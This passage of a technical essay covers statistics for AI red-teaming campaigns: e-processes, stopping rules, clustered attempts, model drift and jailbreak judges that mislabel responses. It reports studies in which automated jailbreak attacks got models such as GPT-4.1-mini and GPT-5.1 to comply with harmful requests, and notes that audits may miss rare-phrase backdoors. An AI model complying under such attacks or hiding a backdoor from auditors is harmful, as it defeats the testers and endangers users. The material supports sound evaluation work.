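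In the running example, with the Beta(1, 69) prior restricted to rates above 1%, four failures in 100 attempts give an ordinary Bayes factor of 34 to 1, enough for an alarm. That factor compares the data with an average over all rates below the limit, and four failures are very improbable at most of those rates. Compared with a rate of exactly 1%, the evidence is only 6.5 to 1. A fifth failure within the 100 attempts would raise it to just over 20 to 1. With this change, the alarm needs one more failure, but the false alarm rate at the limit falls from about 17% to at most 5%.

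### What a poor prior costs

A poor prior makes the testers slower to detect an unsafe model, and sometimes unable to. With the bet on 3%, the evidence grows on average only if the true failure rate is above 1.8%. The evidence against a model with a rate of 1.5% therefore shrinks as the attempts accumulate, even though that rate exceeds the limit. A bet on 10% is worse. Each failure then multiplies the evidence by 10, but each clean attempt reduces it by 9%, so the evidence shrinks on average at any rate below 4%. Testers who make only this bet could miss a model that fails at three times the limit.

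Polson and colleagues simulated a test with a badly chosen alternative, comparing a probability of 0.5 against 0.80 when the truth was 0.55. The tested value, 0.5, was wrong but much closer to the truth than the alternative. The logarithm of the evidence fell by 0.154 per observation on average, and none of 500 simulated runs reached the threshold within 300 observations.

Spreading the prior over several rates protects against a wrong guess and delays the alarm relatively little. Suppose the gambler puts 25 cents on each of 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. If the true rate is 3%, the total is always at least a quarter of what the whole dollar would have earned on 3%. The alarm therefore comes no later than when the whole dollar on 3% would have grown to $80, instead of $20. By the growth formula, this takes about 333 attempts instead of 228. The extra 105 attempts are a real drawback, but a much smaller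 one than that of betting everything on 10%.

The testers should therefore choose a prior that gives the test high power to detect the failure rates they most want to find. An outside evaluator who disagrees with that prior can still accept the limit on the false alarm rate.

### Letting the data choose the bet

Comparing the limit with the rate that fits the data best, *k*/*n*, avoids the need for a prior, but this ratio uses the maximised likelihood and isn't an e-process. If the first attempt fails, the best-fitting rate is 100%, which makes the data 100 times as probable as the limit does. If the first attempt is clean and the second fails, the ratio is 25 to 1. Either result would trigger an alarm set at 20 to 1, and if the true failure rate is at the limit, there is a 2% chance of one or the other.

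Polson and colleagues measured false rejections over a longer run. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which the tested probability of 0.5 was correct, checked the ratio after every observation, and stopped when it reached 20 to 1 or after 500 observations. The likelihood ratio of 0.65 to 0.5 led to a false rejection in 4.2% of experiments, compared with 22.5% for the ratio using the maximised likelihood.

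The difference comes from when the gambler chooses the bet. Someone who picks the winning horse after the race will always seem to have made money. In an example by the same researchers, one gambler bets everything on heads and another bets everything on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, the richer of the two has always doubled their money, but the average of the two fortunes is still 1. Testers may therefore average over bets, but they may not pick the best one afterwards.

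The same mistake can occur when a study tests several things at once. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulated trials that compared six doses of a drug with a shared control group. One valid rule gave each dose its own e-process and required it to reach six times the usual threshold. It produced a false positive in 0.80% of 60,000 trials. The figure was 7.26% for a different rule that selected the best-looking dose without correcting for the selection. A red team that tests six types of attack and raises an alarm on the worst would likewise need evidence of 120 to 1 for any single type. It could instead start all six e-processes together and require their average to reach 20 to 1. The average is never less sensitive, because one process at 120 is enough to bring it to 20.

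Testers can still learn from the data, as long as they set each bet using only earlier attempts. Before attempt 201, for example, they may estimate the failure rate from the first 200 attempts and bet on that estimate if it is above the limit. Because each bet is fixed before its result is known, the proof of Ville's inequality still holds.

### A test for changes in a model's behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this freedom to let a neural network place the bets. They wanted to find out whether a model's behaviour had changed since an earlier evaluation, for instance because the developer had trained it further. An auditor who can only send prompts to the model may want a cheap check for such changes before paying for another full evaluation.

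The auditor sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring program gives each response a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. The network converts the two scores into two numbers, *φ* for the original model and *φ*′ for the current one, each smaller than 1/2 in size. The evidence is then multiplied by

(1 + *φ* − *φ*′) / e^*ε*.

Here *ε* is the most change the auditor will tolerate, measured as the largest average difference between *φ* and *φ*′ that any allowed network could produce. If the change is within the tolerance, the numerator is on average at most 1 + *ε*, which is never more than e^*ε*, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. After each batch, the auditor retrains the network on all the scores so far to make the evidence grow as fast as possible on the next batch. The auditor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20 to 1.

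In the first experiment, no change was acceptable. The researchers took three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral 7B) and trained them further to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. They compared the toxicity of each version's responses with the original model's, running the test 48 times per version with up to 2,000 prompts. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts when the change was larger.

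The experiment measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. But 24 repetitions are too few to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 6%, so the proof supports the 5% ceiling much better than the experiment does.

The 2024 preprint by Richter, He and colleagues describes two tests with a tolerance. In the first, the tolerance was the change in toxicity that different sampling settings would produce. The test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that had been trained on unrelated tasks. The most toxic of these, trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. In the second, the tolerance was the difference in translation quality that better prompting makes. This test distinguished Llama 3 from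 a stronger multilingual model after only 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that activates on a rare phrase. If the prompts never include the phrase, the scores don't change. A red team could use the test to decide whether an updated model needs a new campaign, but failing to detect a change would only tell them about behaviour that ordinary prompts bring out.

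### The price of unlimited looks

An e-process controls the type I error rate under every possible schedule of looks, including many that the testers will never use, and this usually reduces its power. Sokolova and Sokolov measured the loss in simulated trials that compared response rates in two groups, with 20 evenly spaced looks and a type I error rate of at most 2.5%. A group-sequential boundary designed for those looks detected the drug's effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for an e-process and 68.8% for a Bayesian rule whose posterior threshold was raised to about 99.8% to control errors. With an unadjusted threshold of 97.5%, the Bayesian rule produced false positives in about 13.5% of trials.

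The 14-percentage-point gap depends on the schedule of looks. A group-sequential boundary becomes stricter with each added look, while the threshold for an e-process stays the same. Sokolova and Sokolov found that the e-process had higher power under continuous monitoring.

The loss of power is larger in comparison with a trial that has a single look at the end. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) applied an e-process to trials with enough patients to give a conventional test 80% power, and power fell to between 47% and 50%. In trials designed for 90% power, it fell to about 64%. The e-process made false rejections in 2.1% to 3.5% of trials, below the permitted 5%. When it detected an effect, it typically did so about halfway through the trial.

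In the running example, tests that stay valid whenever the campaign stops need extra failures to raise an alarm. The table compares three e-processes with the five-look design that uses a 98% posterior threshold and has a false alarm rate of 4.3% at the limit.

| Attempts so far | Five planned looks, 98% | Bet on 2% | Bet on 3% | Beta(1, 69) above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
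| 400 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 600 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 800 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 21 |

The bet on 2% requires one or two more failures than the planned design at every look. The bet on 3% requires no extra failures at attempt 400 but three more by the end, because 18 failures in 1,000 attempts are no more likely under a 3% failure rate than under a 1% rate. The e-processes can also raise an alarm between these looks, which partly makes up for the extra failures they require.

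#### Where the unused error goes

With the bet on 3%, the actual false alarm rate at the limit is a little over 3%, not 5%. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show exactly where the remainder goes. Suppose each bet is fair, as it is at a failure rate of exactly 1%. The gambler's expected money at the end is then 1 dollar, and it divides into three parts:

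1 = 20 × (probability of reaching 20) + (average excess over 20) + (average money left in campaigns that never reach 20).

The last two averages cover all campaigns, counting zero for each campaign to which they do not apply. If the true rate is below the limit, the gap has a fourth part, which is the money lost to unfavourable bets. In the running example, most of the gap comes from the excess. The final failure triples the evidence, so a campaign at 15 to 1 jumps past 20 to 1 to reach 45 to 1.

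For a likelihood ratio, the last part equals the probability of missing the effect if the alternative is true. In one example, de la Peña and colleagues test a probability of 0.5 against 0.6 with at most 150 observations. At a threshold of 20, the false rejection rate is 2.95% and the last part is 0.36, so the test detects the effect 64% of the time.

Testers who commit to a maximum number of observations can lower the threshold to bring the false rejection rate closer to 5%. In the same example, a threshold of 13.2 brings the rate to 4.99% and power to 71%. The gain was negligible when the alternative was 0.9, because 50 observations were enough to detect it almost every time. If the testers continue past the maximum, the lower threshold no longer guarantees 5%. A lower threshold is sometimes safe even without a maximum. In an example with waiting times, a threshold of 16 gives a false rejection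 rate of exactly 5% with no limit on the number of observations, and saves 7% of them.

#### Paying in time instead of power

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) argues that the loss of power is avoidable. Testers can turn any test designed for a single final look into an anytime-valid one that gives the same answer at the end. At each point, they calculate the probability that the final test will reject the tested hypothesis, assuming it is true.

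In the running example, dividing the current probability of a final alarm by its starting value, 4.8%, gives an e-process that starts at 1. It reaches 20 when a final alarm is 96% likely even for a model at the limit, so stopping at 20 is the cautious early-stopping rule that trial statisticians already use. This rule keeps the full 85% chance of detecting a model with a 2% failure rate by attempt 1,000, but it seldom stops early, so testers wait longer for most alarms. It also gains nothing from attempts after the thousandth.

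#### Evidence from model leaderboards

Recent work on leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on shared questions, suggests that tests can stay valid at any stopping time with little sacrifice. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times. Methods designed for one look produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their e-process method.

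They then used real results to compare the methods at a single planned look, halfway through each benchmark. The e-process method confirmed at least as many true differences as the strongest conventional method on five of six benchmarks, and four percentage points fewer on the sixth. At an early planned look, the conventional methods confirmed more. The e-process method did well at halfway partly because each benchmark has a fixed list of questions. As fewer questions remain, the evaluator can rule out more possible final scores. A red team that can keep drawing new attempts doesn't have this advantage.

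Better betting further reduces the data these tests need. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, identified the top five of 15 models on the same six benchmarks. Their method concentrates each bet on the comparisons that earlier scores suggest are wrong and sets its size by what would have earned the most so far, with a penalty for large bets. It needed 41% to 47% fewer questions than Khosravi and Huo's method at the same error limit. The figures from the clinical simulations therefore depend on the particular betting strategies used as well as on anytime validity itself.

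#### Continuing after the planned end

The protection is most valuable when the testers don't know in advance how long the campaign will last. Suppose they have seen 17 failures in 1,000 attempts. The planned five-look design ends without a verdict, one failure short of an alarm, and its calibration doesn't allow for more attempts. Under the bet on 2%, the evidence is 6 to 1 and the testers can continue testing. Five more failures in the next 200 attempts would bring it to 27 to 1, and they could raise the alarm with the same 5% ceiling.

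Another team can also continue the work. Grünwald and colleagues show that e-values from successive studies can be multiplied, even if the second study was run because of the first one's result. If an internal campaign ends at 8 to 1 and an outside evaluator then obtains 3 to 1 from new attempts on the same model, with the same limit and definition of failure, the combined evidence is 24 to 1, as if the second team had bet the first team's winnings.

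A team that wants good power at its planned looks and a valid test at any other time can split its error allowance between two tests. It could calibrate the planned looks to a false alarm rate of 2.5% and also raise an alarm whenever an e-process reaches 40. The total false alarm rate is then at most 5%.

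## When attempts are dependent or the failure rate drifts

Red-team attempts are rarely independent. Teams retry the same prompt, run many prompts through one style of attack, and divide the work among a few testers. Attempts that share a prompt, attack or tester tend to have similar results. The model may also change during the campaign. In either case, both a posterior probability and an e-process can lead to wrong verdicts far more often than their thresholds imply.

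### Counting correlated results as independent

The posterior in the running example depends only on the number of attempts and the number of failures. Suppose a team draws 50 prompts at random, tries each one 20 times, and sees 16 failures in the 1,000 attempts. The posterior probability that the failure rate is above 1% is just over 95%, so the team raises the alarm. It would do the same if all 16 failures came from a single prompt and the other 49 never failed.

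Statisticians measure this kind of similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are prompts. If *ρ* is 0, repeating a prompt is as informative as trying a new one. If it is 1, every attempt on a prompt has the same result. The design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For clusters of *m* attempts each, it is

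1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. Scaling the 16 failures by the same factor gives 2.4 failures in 149 attempts, and the posterior probability drops from 95% to about 70%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance but not the whole distribution.

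More attempts on the same prompts add little information. Repeated attempts on one prompt are never worth more than 1/*ρ* independent attempts, or 3.3 in this example, so the 50 prompts are worth at most 167 independent attempts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an extreme case when language models rated the same items repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, the correlation was lower, at 0.258, but with 20 runs per prompt, the 2,400 responses were still worth only 407 independent responses.

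Attack families and testers form larger clusters, in which even a small correlation matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on an exam benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, which gives a design effect of 1.9, but the highest was 0.036, which gives a design effect of 32. If a red team makes 200 attempts with each of five attack families and the correlation within families is 0.02, its 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 200 independent ones.

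Clustering can also make a published count ambiguous. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for this rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

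### How much prompts differ

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) measured how much harmful requests differ in their chance of success. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, for all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges.

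Their statistical model gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution. Here the beta distribution describes how requests differ, whereas in the running example it describes a tester's uncertainty about a single rate. The number of successes on a request then follows a beta-binomial distribution. For large *N*, the proportion of requests that resist *N* attempts is approximately

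Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*) × *N*^(−*α*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This falls much more slowly than (1 − *p*)^*N*, the proportion if all requests were equally vulnerable.

The difference was large for ADV-LLM, an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model. The fitted distribution implies that about 27% of single attempts succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, according to one judge. For a quarter of the requests, no attempt had succeeded after 1,000 tries. If every request had been equally vulnerable, ten tries would have been enough to succeed on over 95% of them.

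Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the proportion of requests that 1,000 attempts would break, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It took each request's observed success rate as exact, so it treated a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The beta distribution passed their tests of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that succeeded almost always or almost never.

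The correlation between attempts on the same request is 1/(*α* + *β* + 1), which ranges from about 0.06 to 0.63 across the fitted distributions. A campaign of 1,000 attempts, with 20 on each of 50 such requests, would give as much information as about 480 independent attempts at the lowest correlation and about 78 at the highest. These attacks succeeded on 3% to 68% of single attempts, so the correlation could be different for a model whose failure rate is near the 1% limit.

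Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, provide further evidence using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. Their automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts, stopping at the first success. The prompts came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. To estimate the proportion of prompts still unbroken after *s* strategies, the researchers multiplied together, for every strategy *k* up to *s*,

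1 − *d*_*k*/*n*_*k*,

where *n*_*k* is the number of prompts unbroken before strategy *k* and *d*_*k* is the number that it broke. This is the Kaplan-Meier estimator.

If prompts differ, the vulnerable ones break early and later strategies face harder prompts. The results fit this pattern, though the researchers did not test for it directly. Raising the maximum from five strategies to ten increased GPT-5.1's score for completing harmful tasks only from 29.7 to 34.1 out of 100. The comparison between seven languages is stronger evidence. In each language, the attacker broke between 44% and 53% of the prompts against GPT-5.1. If the results in different languages had been independent, fewer than 1% of prompts would have resisted in all seven, but 23% did. Some of this correlation may arise because the attacker used plans written in English for every language.

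The 176 prompts are clustered, since they are four wordings of each of 44 tasks. If the correlation between wordings were 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 93 independent prompts.

### A valid test that fails on repeated prompts

An e-process keeps its guarantee however often the testers check the results, but it can lose that guarantee when they repeat prompts. Suppose 1% of all possible prompts always make the model fail and the rest never do. The average failure rate is then exactly 1%, the limit. The testers draw 50 prompts at random, try each 20 times in a row, and use the bet on a 3% failure rate against 1%, in which each failure triples the evidence.

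If they draw a prompt that always fails, its 20 failures multiply the evidence by about 3.5 billion. This is enough for an alarm unless the prompt is one of the last three. The test therefore raises an alarm if at least one of the first 47 prompts always fails, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99^47 = 38%,

far above the promised 5%.

The bet is fair only on the first attempt with each prompt. If that attempt fails, the next one is certain to fail too, so the gambler triples the money without risk. After two attempts on the first prompt, the expected evidence is 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1.04, which is more than 1. After 20 attempts, it is about 35 million.

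Dependence also badly affects the Bayesian rule, mostly by causing false clearances. With the Beta(1, 69) prior and a look after every attempt, the testers clear a model after 230 attempts without a failure. If attempts were independent and the failure rate were exactly 1%, only 10% of campaigns would begin with 230 clean attempts. With 20 attempts per prompt, every campaign reaches a wrong verdict. In 89% of campaigns the first 12 prompts are harmless, which is enough for a false clearance. The other 11% meet a prompt that always fails and end in a false alarm.

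Making one attempt on each of 1,000 freshly drawn prompts brings the e-process's false alarm rate back to at most 5%. This holds even though some prompts always fail and others never do, because the results follow exactly the same distribution as if every prompt failed 1% of the time.

### The exact condition

The 5% ceiling holds as long as no bet is favourable, given the past, a condition that *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states for such tests in general. For an alarm at the 1% limit, this means

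Pr(attempt *t* fails, given everything seen before it) ≤ 1%, for every *t*.

"Everything seen" includes the earlier results and any other information the testers use to place bets or decide when to stop. A test for clearance needs the opposite condition, that the probability is always at least 1%.

The condition helps to separate harmless departures from harmful ones. The table assumes that the average failure rate is at most 1%.

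| Departure from identical, independent attempts | Does the condition for an alarm hold? |
|---|---|
| Prompts differ, but each is freshly drawn and tried once | Yes |
| Testers repeat prompts that differ in vulnerability | No, because a failure makes another more likely |
| Testers run many attempts with one randomly chosen attack family before changing to another | No, if some families succeed more than 1% of the time |
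| The developer updates the model, and every version meets the limit | Yes |
| The developer updates the model, and one version exceeds the limit | No, while that version is under test |
| Attacks improve during the campaign but never succeed more than 1% of the time | Yes |
| Attacks improve until they succeed more than 1% of the time | No, from that point on |

Testers who choose each attack from earlier results can also break the condition, since they may move towards attacks that work.

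When the failure rate drifts, an alarm is evidence that the rate exceeded the limit at some point, perhaps in a version that the developer has since replaced. A clearance can be just as outdated. Suppose a model never fails in the first 200 attempts, and the developer then replaces it with a version that fails 3% of the time. The new version has a 40% chance of getting through the next 30 attempts without a failure. If it does, the Bayesian rule clears it at attempt 230. If the testers had started with the new version, the chance of 230 attempts without a failure would have been 0.1%.

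The simplest protection is to test one fixed version and restart the count after any update. If the developer can change the model without notice, outside testers could periodically run Richter and colleagues' test for changes in behaviour.

#### Never above the limit, or not above it on average

A team may care more about the average failure rate during a campaign than about the highest rate. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) makes a similar distinction between a strong hypothesis, that one forecaster is never better than another, and a weak hypothesis, that it is no better on average. A test can correctly reject the strong hypothesis even when the weak one is true, so the paper constructs an e-process for the weak one.

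In a campaign, the weak hypothesis is that the running average of the conditional failure probabilities never exceeds 1%. If an e-process uses the same bet throughout, the probability of wrongly rejecting this hypothesis is still at most 5%, because for a given average failure rate, the product of the expected multipliers is largest when the rate is constant.

Suppose attacks improve so that the failure rate is 0.5% for the first 500 attempts and 1.5% for the next 500. The running average never exceeds 1%, and a constant bet on 3% keeps the false-alarm rate under its ceiling. But a team that bets nothing until attempt 500 and then bets on 3% will raise an alarm in about 17% of campaigns, because the later failure rate is above 1% even though the average is not. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) proves the general point with a counterexample in which a test with changing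 bets is valid if every step meets the limit, but not if only the average does. Letting earlier results determine the bet can make a test more powerful, but it can also remove the protection against drift that a constant bet provides.

### Making the prompt or the tester the unit

If new prompts are easy to obtain, making a single attempt on each one is usually the best solution. If the team wants to repeat prompts, it can place one bet per prompt instead of one per attempt. Let *y* be the proportion of attempts on a prompt that fail. The evidence is then multiplied by

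1 + 2.02 × (*y* − 0.01).

A prompt that fails on every attempt multiplies the evidence by 3, and one that never fails multiplies it by 0.98. These are the same multipliers that the original bet applies to a single attempt. If the average failure rate is at most 1%, the expected multiplier is at most 1, however strongly the attempts on a prompt are correlated.

The drawback is that 50 prompts provide only 50 bets, even with 1,000 attempts. In the example with prompts that always or never fail, an early alarm would require three failing prompts among the first 17. Repeating prompts is still useful for learning how much they differ. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated *α* most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

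This method assumes that the team draws prompts at random from the population it wants to judge. Fifty variations on one person's idea do not meet that requirement. Drawing repeatedly at random from a fixed list of 50 prompts gives a valid test of the average failure rate for that list, but provides little evidence about other prompts.

Kaur argues that when attackers adapt to the model's responses, a whole campaign should count as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last. Another independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. This deals with dependence between one tester's attempts, but few developers can hire enough testers to measure a 1% failure rate this way. It also assumes that the testers resemble the attackers the developer is worried about.

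### Random order

Shuffling the attempts prevents the early results from all coming from one prompt or attack family, but it does not remove the correlation. In the example with 50 prompts, shuffling all 1,000 attempts reduces the false alarm rate only from 38% to a little under a third, because a prompt that always fails still contributes 20 failures. Shuffling also cannot protect against a model update, which affects every later attempt regardless of the order.

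### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates a separate failure rate for each prompt and the distribution of those rates. When a prompt has few attempts, the model also uses results from the other prompts to estimate its rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways to calculate intervals when questions come in clusters. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters contained the true value as often as they should across different sample sizes.

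*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute based on a hierarchical model. The tool stops testing when the interval for the tested model's average score is narrow enough, rather than when the score is clearly above or below a limit. In nine test settings, it would have cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% while changing the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

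The tool assumes that the order of the results carries no information and that evaluators present prompts in random order. Pilditch warns that the tool's stopping decisions may not be valid if the model drifts or evaluators choose prompts adaptively.

Its default settings are also a poor match for a 1% limit. The prior is centred on a failure rate of 50% and assigns a 99.9% probability to a typical prompt failing more than 1% of the time. The software sets a minimum rate of 0.25% for each prompt, so it cannot represent prompts that never fail. Users can change the prior, and the tool requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated rate is below 1%. But the lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so this stricter requirement never applied. Pilditch tested the requirement separately on simulated data.

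In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this partly to small samples and partly to a mismatch, because the tool estimates the average rate for the tested prompts but the simulation compared this with the average for all possible prompts. The mismatch can explain nearly all of the shortfall. With ten attempts per prompt, the choice of prompts contributed about as much variance as the randomness of the responses, and leaving it out would by itself reduce coverage from 94% to about 82%. Testers who want a verdict on new prompts should therefore use the interval for the average over all possible prompts.

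Hierarchical models also depend on the assumed distribution of failure rates. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group of unbreakable requests when a beta distribution does not fit. With few failures, a red team would struggle to tell whether a beta distribution with or without this group fits better. A hierarchical posterior doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate, so the team needs to calibrate its thresholds by simulation, using clusters like those in the real campaign and several plausible correlations.

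A less demanding method is available for comparisons. Talokar and colleagues compared languages with a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that the next strategy succeeds. They gave each harmful task its own baseline, so they didn't need to assume how difficulty varies between tasks, though they did assume that a language has the same proportional effect on every task. This method can show that attacks work better in Urdu than in English, but it does not estimate an overall failure rate to compare with a limit.

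### E-processes with room for contamination

A team can also design an e-process that tolerates limited contamination. Suppose unforeseen problems could raise the failure probability of any attempt by up to half a percentage point. The team can then test 3% against 1.5% instead of against 1%. If the true rate is 3%, the evidence takes about 507 attempts to reach 20 to 1, compared with 228 for the original test. Richter and colleagues' allowance for a tolerable change works in a similar way.

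Alternatively, the team can allow for a fixed number of arbitrary results. In the bet on 3% against 1%, changing a clean attempt to a failure multiplies the evidence by 3.06. To protect against *m* such changes, the team can raise the threshold from 20 to

20 × 3.06^*m*.

The threshold is about 187 for two changes and over 100 billion for a prompt that contributes 20 unwanted failures, so this method is practical only for a few isolated errors. For both methods, the team must know the maximum contamination before the campaign begins.

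## When the judge mislabels responses

Wrong labels also contaminate the results, and testers can measure how often by having people check a sample of the judge's work. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the proportion of real failures that it flags. Its false positive rate, *f*, is the proportion of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge flags a proportion

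*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

of all responses. A posterior or an e-process based on the judge's labels measures this flagged rate instead of *p*.

### False positives and false alarms

A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, fails about 5 times in 1,000 attempts. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 4.5 of those failures on average, along with about 10 of the 995 acceptable responses. The flagged rate is therefore about 1.4%, and only 31% of the flags are real failures.

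False positives have a large effect because failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out that the relative error includes the false positive rate divided by the true failure rate. Here, as a share of the true failure rate, missed failures lower the flagged rate by 10% and false positives raise it by 199%.

More attempts make the wrong verdict more likely. The table is based on the Beta(1, 69) prior, a 95% threshold and a single look at the end.

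| Attempts | Flags needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 28 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 63 | 88% |

With correct labels, the chance at 1,000 attempts would be below 0.01%. An e-process that spreads its bets over all rates above 1% will also almost surely raise an alarm eventually. It remains a valid test of the flagged rate, which is above 1%. With this judge, the same would happen to any model that ever fails, because false positives alone bring the flagged rate to the 1% limit.

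### Missed failures and false clearances

A judge that rarely flags anything causes the opposite error. Suppose its sensitivity is 50% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% then has a flagged rate of 0.85%, below the limit. If the testers check the results only once, at attempt 1,000, they would clear this model 15% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the labels were correct.

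*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true failure rate from zero flags. Even if testers knew that the sensitivity was exactly 20% for every response, the absence of flags would be weak evidence of a low failure rate. A model at the 1% limit would have a 63% chance of producing no flags in 230 attempts, compared with 10% under a perfect judge.

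Software can add to the missed failures. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that when the judge could not score a response, red-teaming tools often recorded it as a failed attack. These responses include truncated answers and answers the provider blocked, and the researchers expect them to be more common when an attack is working. If a fifth of real failures are unscoreable, a sensitivity of 90% drops to 72%. A cautious team can count unscoreable responses as failures when it tests for clearance and as non-failures when it tests for an alarm.

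### Measured error rates

Studies from 2026 found very different judge error rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared automated labels with human labels on 600 attempts. Its judge, which combined three scores from one language model, wrongly flagged 2.3% of acceptable responses and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported 37.9% false positives and 16.4% missed failures in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for the industry consortium MLCommons. They deliberately chose a judge that missed few failures, which tends to raise the false positive rate.

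In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six published judges on the same human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one dataset and 3.9% on another, and its other scores imply that it missed about 9% of successful jailbreaks in the first dataset.

Noumi and colleagues analyse the simple phrase-matching scorers that come with many red-teaming tools. They began after one tool reported many successful jailbreaks that were actually refusals quoting the harmful request. They put the scorers' sensitivity at roughly 90% and their false positive rate at roughly 30%, but give no measurements to support these figures. At those rates, if 5% of attacks succeed, only about 14% of flagged responses are real jailbreaks.

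The table applies these error rates to a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%.

| Judge | False positives | Missed failures | Flagged rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 31% |
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% | 2.7% | 14% |
| JADES, first dataset | 5.8% | about 9% | 6.2% | 7% |
| Phrase-matching scorers | 30% | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Maple and colleagues | 37.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 1.1% |

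Even the best measured false positive rate is more than twice the 1% limit, so the choice of judge can determine the verdict. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million responses from a small model. One flagged 4.4% of the responses, the other flagged 0.3%, and both flagged only 0.12%.

The human labels are imperfect too. One person labelled most of the MLCommons reference set after nine reviewers had tested their agreement on 40 responses.

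A judge's false positive and false negative rates may also vary across attempts. Timm and colleagues' judge had a false positive rate of 7.6% for chemical weapons and under 3% in every other field, and it missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison between models can mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it flags 46% of one model's responses and 60% of the other's.

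### Human review of every flag

The simplest fix is to have a human reviewer check each flag and count only confirmed failures. If the reviewer is right, the confirmed rate is *s* × *p*, which can't exceed the true rate. An alarm test therefore still has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter when the team stops, and the team doesn't need to know the judge's error rates.

Missed failures make the test slower. If a model fails 3% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, the bet on a 3% failure rate takes about 306 attempts to reach 20 to 1, instead of 228. People would have to review only about 11 flags over those 306 attempts. With the MLCommons judge, they would have to review almost 400 flags per 1,000 attempts, and do so very accurately, because wrongly confirming even 3% of the false flags would add more than a percentage point to the measured failure rate.

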